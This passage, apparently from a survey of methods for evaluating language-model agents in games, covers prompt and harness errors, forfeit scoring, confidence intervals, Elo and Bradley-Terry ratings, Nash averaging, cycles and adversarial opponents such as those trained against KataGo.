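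### Prompts that favour one style of play

A valid move can still depend heavily on how the evaluator described the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this by having GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku play Strategic Claim against copies of themselves under three prompts. The original prompt was a short narrative about claims and challenges, the second was an academic description of the rules, and the third was a bare list of payoffs. Each model played ten games per prompt.

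Another silent default, this time in the analysis, led the first release to report wrongly that rewording the prompt eliminated bluffing. The program that computed bluff rates read each game's history from a log field that was missing for the reworded prompts. When it found no observations, it returned a rate of 0.0 instead of a missing value. Nearly all the moves were valid, and recounting them reversed the result.

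| Bluff rate with a low number | Original | Academic | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

An evaluator using only the original prompt would call GPT-4o-mini a cautious player and Haiku a frequent bluffer. With either of the other two wordings, GPT-4o-mini bluffed slightly more than Haiku, though the difference is within sampling error. The main study used the original wording throughout. Its comparison is fair in that all the models received the same prompt, but different wording could have changed their ranking.

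Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that the prompts differ in more than tone. Only the original uses the word "bluff", with a worked example. The other two show the range of legal claims each round, starting from the player's own number, which draws attention to how much the player could exaggerate. Separating these influences would require varying one at a time. Because they ran ten games per condition, Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat the results as evidence about the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

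### Wrong rules and broken feedback

A prompt can also be wrong about the game. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested 12 models on XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames. In every position, the model's side can force checkmate, and the model plays against a strong engine. Each model tried each position three times under each of two conditions, for 357 trials per model per condition.

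In the "sighted" condition, the harness showed the board and the legal moves after every turn and let models try out lines on a copy of the board. In the restricted condition, it showed the board once, after which models had to follow the game from a list of moves. Failed trials ended very differently in the two conditions:

| How failed trials ended | Sighted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Lost on the board | 76.1% | 66.0% |
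| Resigned | 18.4% | 3.2% |
| Forfeited | 3.5% | 28.2% |
| Repetition or move limit | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Number of failed trials | 4,106 | 4,206 |

The restricted forfeits are weak evidence that models without a board lose track of the pieces. More than half came from two models that usually forfeited before anyone had moved. Mistral Large 3 did so in 310 of its 357 trials, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 313. Without these two models, forfeits fall to about 15 percent of the failures.

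The most likely cause is the prompt. The restricted prompt described the standard opening position, but the first message then showed the actual endgame. In this condition, 70.5 percent of the first-turn moves that the harness rejected would have been legal only from the standard opening, compared with 2.6 percent in the sighted condition. When Chai and colleagues reran two of the strongest models with a corrected prompt, still withholding the board, both did far better.

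These forfeits still carry some information, since all 12 models faced the same contradiction and Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeited only 0.3 percent of its restricted trials. Noticing that the board doesn't match its description is useful, but the condition was meant to test a different ability.

The sighted prompt had an error too. Under its stated rules, a model that took too many actions in one turn would have a move forced on it, but the harness declared the game lost instead. Twenty-five trials ended that way.

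A software fault also made the harness report "No" all 57,000 times it told a model whether a move gave check. Chai and colleagues replayed every game with a separate rules program and corrected the labels, including 6,034 checkmates that had been recorded as stalemates. Those corrections changed no winners because stalemate also loses in Chinese chess. Twenty trials did become wins because the defender had broken the rule against repeated checks. The replays cannot show how the models would have played with correct information.

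The rule text of newly invented games also needs checking. *GENSTRAT* checked its 50 rulebooks and found flaws in 34, mostly missing details such as which card a player must discard. To see whether the flaws affected models' decisions, the researchers gave models prompts that were identical except for one clarified sentence. In the 12 games tested this way, only one correction, to a sentence about an auction, changed any decisions. The researchers also asked a model from a different family to rebuild each game from its rulebook alone, then compared the result with the real program. In a trial with planted rule changes, this method caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged none of the harmless ones.

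### Retries are part of the test

The wording of the retry request after an illegal move can affect how often a model forfeits. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) studied eight small models on Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The usual practice is to leave the rejected move in the conversation, add an error message, and ask again. On average, this made the same illegal move about four times as likely per token, mainly because the model could now copy it from the text.

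The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and one showed the opposite effect. It also depended on how likely the model had been to play the move before the error message. Moves that a model was already about to play became less likely after the message, but the model still repeated 38 percent of them. Telling it not to repeat the move made no difference. Erasing the failed attempt and asking again worked worst, because a model that always picks its most likely answer will give the same answer to the same prompt. Describing the error without naming the move worked best on average.

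The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the top-ranked models, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to those. On XiangqiBench, the four strongest models recovered from at least 88 percent of rejected moves within three further actions, while Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5 percent. Still, two evaluators that both allow "three retries" may be running different tests if only one repeats the bad move in the error message.

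### Should a forfeit count as a loss?

Whether forfeits count as losses can change which model ranks higher. In the matches that Kolasani and colleagues ran against a random chess player, DeepSeek-R1 won 7 games, drew 5 and forfeited 18. Counting draws as half and forfeits as losses, it scored 32 percent. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 games, lost one and never forfeited, for 48 percent. If we drop the forfeits, DeepSeek-R1's score rises to 79 percent, while Qwen2.5-Max's stays at 48.

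The argument for counting forfeits as losses is that a player who can't produce a legal move has failed at the game, and anyone who uses the agent will face the same failures. Dropping forfeited games also biases the sample. Difficult positions tend to require more reasoning, which leads to more cut-off answers, so the remaining games may be disproportionately easy. An agent could even improve its score by forfeiting whenever it was losing.

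The argument against counting forfeits as losses is that a forfeit is weak evidence about strategy. It may result from the required format, a tight token limit or a false statement in the prompt, and a different harness might prevent it. It also gives the opponent an unearned win. Supplying the legal moves doesn't always prevent forfeits. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B forfeited many games even when given the list of legal moves.

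Each argument is right for a different claim. Forfeits should count if the claim is about how well an agent performs with its harness. If it is about the quality of a model's decisions, the evaluator should report the score with and without forfeits, together with the number of forfeits. Sometimes the choice does not affect a model's rank. Qwen 3.7 Max forfeited about a quarter of its sighted trials on XiangqiBench, nearly always by failing to issue a command. Its win rate is 6.2 percent with those trials and 8.3 percent without them, and it ranks third either way.

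Failures caused by the evaluator should count toward neither score. If the prompt misstated a rule or the token limit was too low, the evaluator should fix the fault and replay the games.

Time-outs and service errors are harder to classify, since a slow reply may be the provider's fault or the result of a model thinking too long. Kolasani and colleagues excluded affected games when the opponent was the random player, because they wanted to study behaviour, and counted them when it was the chess engine, because they wanted realistic conditions. Chai and colleagues excluded affected games and left out three models that couldn't complete the test. They also disclose that requests that failed on every attempt left no record, so nobody knows how many there were.

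### A checking procedure

1. Play a few complete games with every model in every kind of game before the main run, and read the raw replies. Raise the token limit if any break off.
2. Save the full prompt, the raw reply, the reason it ended and the action the parser took from it. Log failed requests too.
3. Mark every substituted move as a substitute. Where data are missing, the analysis should return "missing" and never zero.
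4. Extract the actions from the raw replies a second time, preferably with separately written code, and compare them with the record. Report the share of valid moves for each model in each game, and look for situations where it drops.
5. Report the share of games that contain at least one invalid move as well. If 1 percent of moves are invalid and a player makes 40 moves a game, about a third of the games will be affected.
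6. Replay the recorded moves through an independent rules program, and compare the rules in the prompt with what the game program does.
7. Swap seats, with each pair of models playing the same deal or starting position from both sides. If one game of a pair has to go, drop or replay the other too, so that neither model keeps the better seat more often.
8. If the claim concerns a style of play, such as bluffing or cooperation, repeat some games with a reworded prompt.
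9. Sort the results into wins, draws, losses on the board, resignations, forfeits and technical failures. Then compute every score with and without the games that contain invalid moves or forfeits, and rerun the matches if the conclusion changes.

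## Computing win rates, margins and ratings

Once the record contains only real moves, an evaluator can compute a score from it. The simplest is the share of games an agent won. Playing the same match again would give a somewhat different share, so the score needs an interval around it to show how much could be due to luck.

### Win rates and their intervals

Suppose an agent wins a share *p* of its *n* games. The textbook 95 percent interval extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. This formula breaks down for an agent that never wins, because *p* = 0 gives an interval of zero width, as if 30 losses proved that a win was impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. Its two ends are

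(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence and 1.645 for 90 percent. For an agent with no wins, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²).

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on *Beyond All Reason*, an open-source real-time strategy game, with 30 games per setting against the game's built-in computer players. In the setting where the model and two computer allies faced four computer opponents, seven of the models lost all 30 games, even at the easiest level. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with no wins in 30 games could still have a true win rate of up to about 8 percent at 90 percent confidence (2.706 ÷ 32.706). At 95 percent confidence, the limit is 11 percent.

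The eighth model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won five games, which gives its win rate an interval of 8 to 30 percent. Its lead over any single rival is borderline, because if two equally good agents won five games between them, one of them would win all five about one time in 16. Its lead over the other seven as a group is much firmer, because they won none of their 210 games. People using the same interface won all ten of their games. Kim and colleagues give no intervals for people because they consider ten games too few, but ten wins out of ten still put the lower limit at 79 percent, far above any model's win rate.

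Whether a result looks conclusive can depend on the confidence level. The harness that Kim and colleagues built won 14 of 20 head-to-head games against the strongest rival harness, with the same model in both. The 90 percent confidence interval for its win rate, 52 to 84 percent, lies entirely above 50 percent, but the 95 percent interval, 48 to 85 percent, does not. An evaluator should therefore choose the confidence level before seeing the results.

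The Wilson formula assumes that every game is a win or a loss. The bootstrap is the usual tool for games with draws, or for any score more complicated than a share of wins. A program samples *n* games at random from the record, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the scores serve as the interval.

### Chips and the luck of the deal

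In poker, the usual score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average per hand is that average plus or minus 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the result of a single hand and *n* is the number of hands. Multiplying by 100 gives the interval for the score. If *s* is 20 big blinds, the margin after 1,000 hands is plus or minus 124 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice GPT-5.2's lead of 46.6 on Game Arena's poker table. After 20,000 hands the margin falls to 28, and reducing it to 10 would take about 154,000 hands.

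Better design can reduce the number of hands needed. The first step is to have the agents swap seats. In the two-player card game in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents that moved first won 63.4 percent of 612,500 games, so an agent that always moved first would look much stronger than a copy of itself that always moved second.

Swapping seats on the same deal also removes much of the luck. Suppose one set of cards is worth about 20 big blinds to whoever sits in the first seat. Agent A sits there and wins 23. The evaluator then replays the same cards with the seats reversed, and A loses 17. Each result mostly reflects the cards, but their average, a gain of 3, comes from how the two agents played. The method requires that neither agent remember the first hand when playing the second.

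The two hands of a pair are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole deals and keep both hands together. Resampling single hands would ignore that luck cancels within each pair, and the interval would be too wide.

In other designs, treating linked results as independent makes the interval too narrow. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten models through 22 social games. In team games, it compared every player on one side with every player on the other, so a two-against-three game counted as six identical outcomes. This turned 1,012 competitive games per model into about 3,700 outcomes. The paper computed its intervals by resampling these outcomes, although six copies of one result contain no more information than one. Resampling whole games might give intervals about twice as wide.

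#### AIVAT

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) goes further by estimating the luck in each hand and subtracting it from the result. The method needs a program that estimates how much each situation is worth to a player. Suppose the last shared card is about to be dealt. One card in five would make the player's position worth 90 chips, and any other would make it worth −10. Before the card is dealt, the position is worth 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10 chips. If a good card comes, the player has gained 80 chips by luck, so AIVAT subtracts 80 from the result of the hand. If a bad card comes, AIVAT adds 20.

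These corrections average out to zero (0.2 × 80 = 0.8 × 20), so they don't favour either player in the long run, even if the program's estimates are poor. Poor estimates just remove less of the noise.

AIVAT can make the same kind of correction for a player's random choices if the evaluator knows the probability of each action. Poker programs can supply these probabilities, but language model agents usually can't. In a match between the two, AIVAT can therefore correct only for the cards and the program's choices. In no-limit poker, the full method cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

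### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Win rates are hard to compare when agents have faced different opponents. A rating system accounts for this by estimating all the agents' strengths together. In the Bradley-Terry model, each agent has a strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). The Elo scale used in chess expresses the same model in logarithms. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, A's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a win.

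| Rating gap | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the stronger agent | 50% | 57% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

To fit the ratings, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A has won 60 of 100 games against B, the best estimate is that A's strength is 1.5 times B's, a gap of 70 rating points. If B has also won 60 of 100 games against C, the model puts A's strength at 2.25 times C's and predicts that A will win 69 percent of their games, though A and C have never played each other. This prediction assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C.

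When the Bradley-Terry model is at its best fit, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if all the agents have played each other equally often, the model ranks them in the same order as their overall win rates.

If an agent has won every game, its rating has no finite best estimate, because a higher rating always fits the results better. This would apply to Codex Astra, which won all 18 of its StarCraft games. The usual remedy, which He and colleagues use, is to pull all the ratings towards the average. The pull is stronger when there are fewer games, so a 50-point gap based on 54 games doesn't mean the same as one based on 1,000.

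The original Elo method updates ratings after every game instead. The new rating is the old one plus *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is often 32. Suppose A and B both start at 1,500 and win one game each. If A wins first, A rises to 1,516 and B falls to 1,484. B then gains slightly more than 16 points for its win, because it now has the lower rating, and finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead.

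This makes sense for human players, whose strength changes over the years, but a fixed model's rating shouldn't depend on the order of its games. *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used the updating method for 20 models and reduced the problem by averaging over three tournaments, each in a random order. Avoiding this dependence on order was one reason He and colleagues chose Bradley-Terry.

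The average rating in a table is arbitrary. It is 1,200 in *Alpha-Kitten*, 1,000 in *SOCIALGYM* and 1,500 in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit, so a rating of 1,250 is above average in the first two and far below average in the third.

### How many games a 50-point gap needs

An agent rated 50 points above another should score 57.15 percent against it. To distinguish this from an even match, the evaluator needs to measure the score to within 7.15 percentage points. For independent games scored between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of *n* games misses the true average by more than *e* to 2 × exp(−2*ne*²). Setting this bound to 5 percent with *e* = 0.0715 gives *n* = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.0715²), or about 360 games.

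Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. The normal approximation behind the textbook interval requires only 188 games for the same precision. But with 188 games, the interval for an agent that is truly 50 points stronger would exclude 50 percent only about half the time. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the evaluator needs about 380 games.

Ten models make 45 pairs, so playing 360 games per pair would take 16,200 games. Evaluators seldom play that many when the games are slow. If a single scale describes the results well, a fitted rating needs fewer games, because it combines each agent's results against all its opponents.

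### Scores that give different orders

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) had six models play two-player hold'em, with 1,000 hands for each of the 15 pairs.

| Model | Hands won | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | +143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.9% | +90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.6% | +87 |
| Grok 4.1 | 61.2% | +40 |
| Mistral Large | 35.7% | −42 |
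| DeepSeek Chat | 63.9% | −318 |

DeepSeek won the most hands and lost by far the most chips. It folded to only 31 percent of raises, less often than any other model. This helped it win many small pots, which averaged 706 chips compared with Gemini's 1,799. But Ohanian concludes that it also kept putting chips into hands it was losing. It went broke and bought back in 164 times. Over the whole test, it put in about 169,000 chips and finished with about 10,000.

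The object of poker is to win chips, so the right-hand column is the better measure of skill, but it is also noisier. Ohanian notes that professionals typically need 50,000 to 100,000 hands to establish a reliable win rate, and each model here played 5,000. The gap of three big blinds between Sonnet and Gemini is not meaningful at that sample size, and Gemini is ahead when profit is measured relative to chips put in. Luck is much less likely to explain DeepSeek's last place.

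Counting games won and counting opponents beaten can also rank agents differently. *Alpha-Kitten* illustrates this with two imaginary agents. The first wins 70 percent of its games against each of two opponents and 45 percent against each of two others, so it wins 57.5 percent of its games overall but only two of its four matches. The second wins 52 percent of its games against each of three opponents and 48 percent against a fourth, so it wins only 51 percent of its games overall but three of its four matches.

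The same thing happened among the paper's own 50 agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning and are not language models. Each pair played a match of 500 games. Ranking the agents by matches won instead of games won moved 23 of them by two or more places, and the agent that was first by games fell to eighth. In a later playoff among the top 20, with 2,000 games per match, that agent lost 11 of its 19 matches but still came second by games, because it won eight matches by large margins and lost the others narrowly.

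Counting games is useful for estimating how much an agent will win against a field like this one, while counting matches is useful for finding an agent that is unlikely to have a losing record against any particular opponent. Counting matches discards information, because winning 1,001 of a match's 2,000 games counts the same as winning 1,400.

Across the 20 agents, playoff rank by either count had little correlation with rank against two language models from outside the playoff (−0.12 by matches and −0.28 by games). The three agents that won the most games against the language models, between 92.5 and 92.8 percent, had finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff by matches. All three came from the training recipe that kept the agents playing fixed opponents instead of mostly copies of themselves. Several agents were close behind them, including the playoff champion at 92.2 percent, so the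 exact order at the top is uncertain.

Counting wins is as poor a measure of cooperation in the Stag Hunt as in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Players do best if they all hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it without the others gets less than one who hunts a hare. He et al. report how often each model outscored another player in the same game. Gemma3-4B never did, which could mean that it always finished behind or that everyone in its games cooperated perfectly and tied. The average payoff would distinguish these cases.

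When agents lose nearly every game, evaluators sometimes measure partial progress. Kim and colleagues recorded each agent's share of the resources, army strength, map vision and enemy units destroyed. These measures can distinguish agents that all have a win rate of zero, but they cannot replace win rates. In duels at the easiest level, Grok 4.6 matched or exceeded Gemini 3.7 Flash in resources, army strength and vision, but Grok won 73 percent of its games and Gemini won all of its games. Grok had weaker units and destroyed fewer enemy units.

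### Separate ratings for separate roles

A single rating can also hide a difference in how well a model plays each role. Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, ran a six-player version of Werewolf in which one model controlled both werewolves and another controlled all four villagers. It gave each model separate ratings for playing the werewolves and the villagers.

| Model | Rating as werewolves | Rating as villagers |
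|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,508 | 1,476 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,168 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,163 | 1,360 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1,077 | 1,274 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 931 | 1,030 |

Kimi K2 is rated 91 points above Qwen3 as werewolves and 183 points below it as villagers. A combined rating would have hidden this reversal. Each pair of models played only ten games, five with each assignment of sides, so each of the seven models in the first tournament played 30 games per side. With 30 games and a near-even score, a rating is uncertain by about 125 points either way. Kimi K2's lead as werewolves could therefore easily be luck, and even the larger gap as villagers is borderline. GPT-5's lead is too big to explain by luck.

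Foaster also publishes a grid of results for individual pairings and describes patterns in it. A typical cell is a 4–1 record, which gives a 95 percent interval of 38 to 96 percent for the win rate. A single cell is therefore weak evidence of which side was stronger, and Foaster advises readers to look at whole rows and columns instead.

A model's two ratings are also hard to compare with each other, since the rules may favour one side. He and colleagues estimated this effect by letting random players fill every seat and measuring the gap that remained between the sides. Comparing different models in the same role is safer. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies sabotage team missions, GPT-5-mini ranked first of ten models on the Resistance side but only in the middle as a spy.

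### Cycles and copies

Ratings place agents on a single scale from weakest to strongest, so they can't represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. Each agent wins 70 percent of its games against one opponent and 30 percent against the other, so all three average 50 percent and receive the same rating. Equal ratings imply that every match is even, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for every pair.

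Now suppose someone enters an exact copy of C. The two split their games evenly, and every other agent has the same results against the copy as against C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 50% |

B now leads, although no agent has changed. Bradley-Terry rates B about 70 points above A and predicts that B will win 60 percent of their games, but B actually wins 30 percent.

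Language model tables often include near-copies, because one company may enter several versions of a model, or the same version at several reasoning settings. If these share a weakness, an opponent that exploits it gains from each additional near-copy.

#### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a solution called Nash averaging, which scores every agent by its results against an equilibrium mix of agents instead of against the existing field. The mix comes from a game in which two players each secretly pick an agent to represent them, and the agents' known win rates decide the payoffs. With A, B and C in a cycle, this game is rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs, and the equilibrium is to pick each agent a third of the time.

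When the copy of C enters, the two versions of C share a third of the probability. B's score is then the average of 30 percent (against A), 50 percent (against itself) and 70 percent (against C or its copy), which is 50 percent. The other agents' scores also stay at 50 percent. C and its copy can divide their third in any way, so there are several equilibria. In such cases, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the probability most evenly.

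The drawback of ignoring redundant entries is that the equilibrium mix may contain very few agents, and a small change in the data can replace them. Suppose we add an agent D to the original cycle, and it beats A, B and C 51 percent of the time each. The equilibrium is then to pick D every time, so only results against D count. If D won 49 percent instead, the equilibrium would leave it out. For a weak fifth agent that wins 20 percent against D and 45 percent against the others, that change would raise its score from 20 to 45, even though its own results stayed the same. Telling 49 percent from 51 reliably takes thousands of games.

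#### Equilibrium ratings

Nash averaging works for two players with opposed interests. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbot comparisons, which also involve a user's prompt. In the paper's imaginary game, a "king" picks a model, a "rebel" picks a challenger, and a third player picks the prompt. The king gains when a judge prefers its model's answer, the rebel gains when the judge prefers the challenger's, and the prompt player gains when the judge clearly prefers one to the other. The game penalizes the rebel for picking the same model as the king.

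A model's equilibrium rating is how much the king would gain by switching to that model while the other two players kept their equilibrium strategies. In equilibrium, the king cannot gain by switching, so the highest possible rating is zero and weaker models have negative ratings.

Games with three players can have several equilibria that lead to different ratings. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either. The rating therefore needs a rule for choosing between equilibria. Spreading probability evenly over all entries would bring back the problem of copies, because with one entry for A and three identical entries for B, B would get three quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similar two entries are by comparing their payoffs in every situation, and count identical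 entries as one. A then gets half the weight, and the three versions of B share the other half.

They also simulated what happens when developers keep adding whichever model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the new models increasingly specialised in the skill that the prompts happened to test most. Under equilibrium ratings, they kept improving across several skills. The simulation used a simple model of development with made-up skills, so it shows that the distortion is possible but not how large it is in practice.

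Kaggle uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf in Game Arena. Six of the eight players are on the villagers' side, so if roles are assigned at random, a model plays that side in about three quarters of its games. An ordinary average would therefore mostly reflect how well it plays that side, much as duplicated prompts skew a chatbot ranking. In an equilibrium between models and roles, a role's weight doesn't depend on how often models played it.

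### How much cycles matter in practice

Zhou and colleagues present cycles as a major finding. They had 20 models play five board games. For each game, they drew an arrow from the winner to the loser of every pair and counted the cycles these arrows formed. Every game had 79 to 93 cycles except chess, which had eight. The longest cycles passed through 17 to 19 of the 20 models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each pair played only three times per game. If coin tosses had decided every match, 285 of the 1,140 possible trios would form a cycle on average, and there would almost always be a loop through all 20 models. In Gomoku (five in a row), DeepSeek V3 averaged 17 wins to two losses while o4-mini averaged one win to 18, so the results weren't pure chance. But long loops can appear without any real cycle in strength. Chess may have had few long loops because most of its games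 were drawn and a draw adds no arrow.

False cycles are much more common when each pair plays few games. Suppose A has a 55 percent chance of winning each game against B or C, and B has the same chance against C. Best-of-three matches will produce a cycle 24 percent of the time, almost as often as coin tosses would. With 500 games per pair, a cycle appears about 1 percent of the time.

*Alpha-Kitten* therefore provides better evidence, though not about language models. Among its top 20 agents, 15 percent of trios formed a cycle, but that figure alone proves little, since 20 equally strong agents would give 25 percent by chance. The stronger evidence is that in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won with a 95 percent interval that excluded an even score. If the ratings had every pair in the right order, luck should produce no more than about five such upsets, so some agents did have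 a real advantage over higher-rated ones.

Most of the margins were modest. The champion won between 49 and 70 percent of its matches against each opponent, and it was clearly among the best however the agents were ordered. The cycles made little difference to choosing a single strong agent, but they made the ratings unreliable for predicting who would win a particular match near the top of the table.

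Overrepresented games can distort a ranking in the same way as copied agents. In the evaluation by He and colleagues, six hidden-role games supplied 43 percent of the competitive episodes, but giving each of the five families of games equal weight produced almost the same overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The overall ranking was still a poor guide to some kinds of game. Its correlation with the ranking from the two competitive economic games was only 0.04, and Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three individual games.

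An evaluator can test for cycles by comparing each pair's actual score with the score that the ratings predict. With 100 games and a prediction near 50 percent, the two should differ by less than 10 percentage points in about 95 percent of pairs. In Kim and colleagues' duels, the leading harness was rated 66 points above the runner-up, which predicts a score of 59 percent, and it scored 70 percent. Over 20 games, luck could easily produce a difference of 11 percentage points. If many more than 5 percent of pairs fall outside their expected range, a single rating is the wrong summary, and the evaluator should publish the full table of results between pairs, with the number of games in each cell.

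## Searching for opponents that beat the agent

A table of head-to-head results can't reveal a weakness that no opponent in it exploited. One of the generated games in *GENSTRAT* uses a jack, a queen and a king, and its rules can reveal who holds the queen. If the other player then bets, they either have the king or are bluffing with the jack. In equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times in 13. The models in the tournament hardly ever bluffed, so GPT-5.4 lost nothing by folding its queen. An opponent who always bet with the jack would have beaten GPT-5.4 each time.

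### What a best response earns

The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, has the same problem. They lose a quarter of a point a game to an opponent who always throws paper, but break even against an equilibrium player and win on average against opponents who throw scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. Against those opponents, rock earns a quarter of a point, paper loses a quarter and scissors breaks even, so the player averages 1/2 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16 of a point a game.

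In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is what a best response earns against it, minus the value of the game. The value, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors, is what the responding player would earn if both players used equilibrium strategies.

If an opponent wins more than the value of the game, the excess is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. An upper bound is much harder to get because it requires computing the best response across every situation that could arise, which is possible in small games but not in Go or no-limit poker. In large games, evaluators therefore have to search for opponents that win.

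### KataGo and the opponents trained to beat it

The best-known search of this kind targeted KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by having it play frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. While planning a move, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict the reply. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

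The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

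Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games, even though KataGo was using 4,096 "visits" per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines). They estimate that this is enough to beat the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

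Amateur players easily beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. Ratings can't represent a cycle like this. A Go expert on the team also learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

#### Defences that worked only against old attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. A later version, at 32 visits, won all 50 games against the old adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

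Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own defence, with more training. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary searched for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

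| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But every defended program still lost often to some opponent, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A program's good record against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand new ones.

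KataGo is a convenient target because anyone can run it on their own computers for millions of games. Language model agents are slower and usually cost money for every move, so evaluators have more often looked for signs that an agent is exploitable than trained an opponent to exploit it.

### Poker against a near-perfect opponent

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that approximates equilibrium play. The program had earlier beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, while strong professionals typically win about 5 against their usual opponents.

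Each model played 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds, and had no tools or calculators. Four simple programs also played. The scores below are in big blinds per 100 hands, corrected for luck using AIVAT.

| Player | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
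| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 |
| *Random moves* | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| *Always bets everything* | −380.6 | 2.2 |

The simple programs provide a baseline for the scores. A program that folds every hand gives up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so it can lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 did about as badly as that program, and GPT-4 did much worse. The top two models and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to rank, but GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be explained by luck. The correction for luck matters a great deal. Without it, GPT-5.4 with extra high reasoning would have finished its 5,000 hands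 ahead by 29 big blinds per 100.

#### Misread cards

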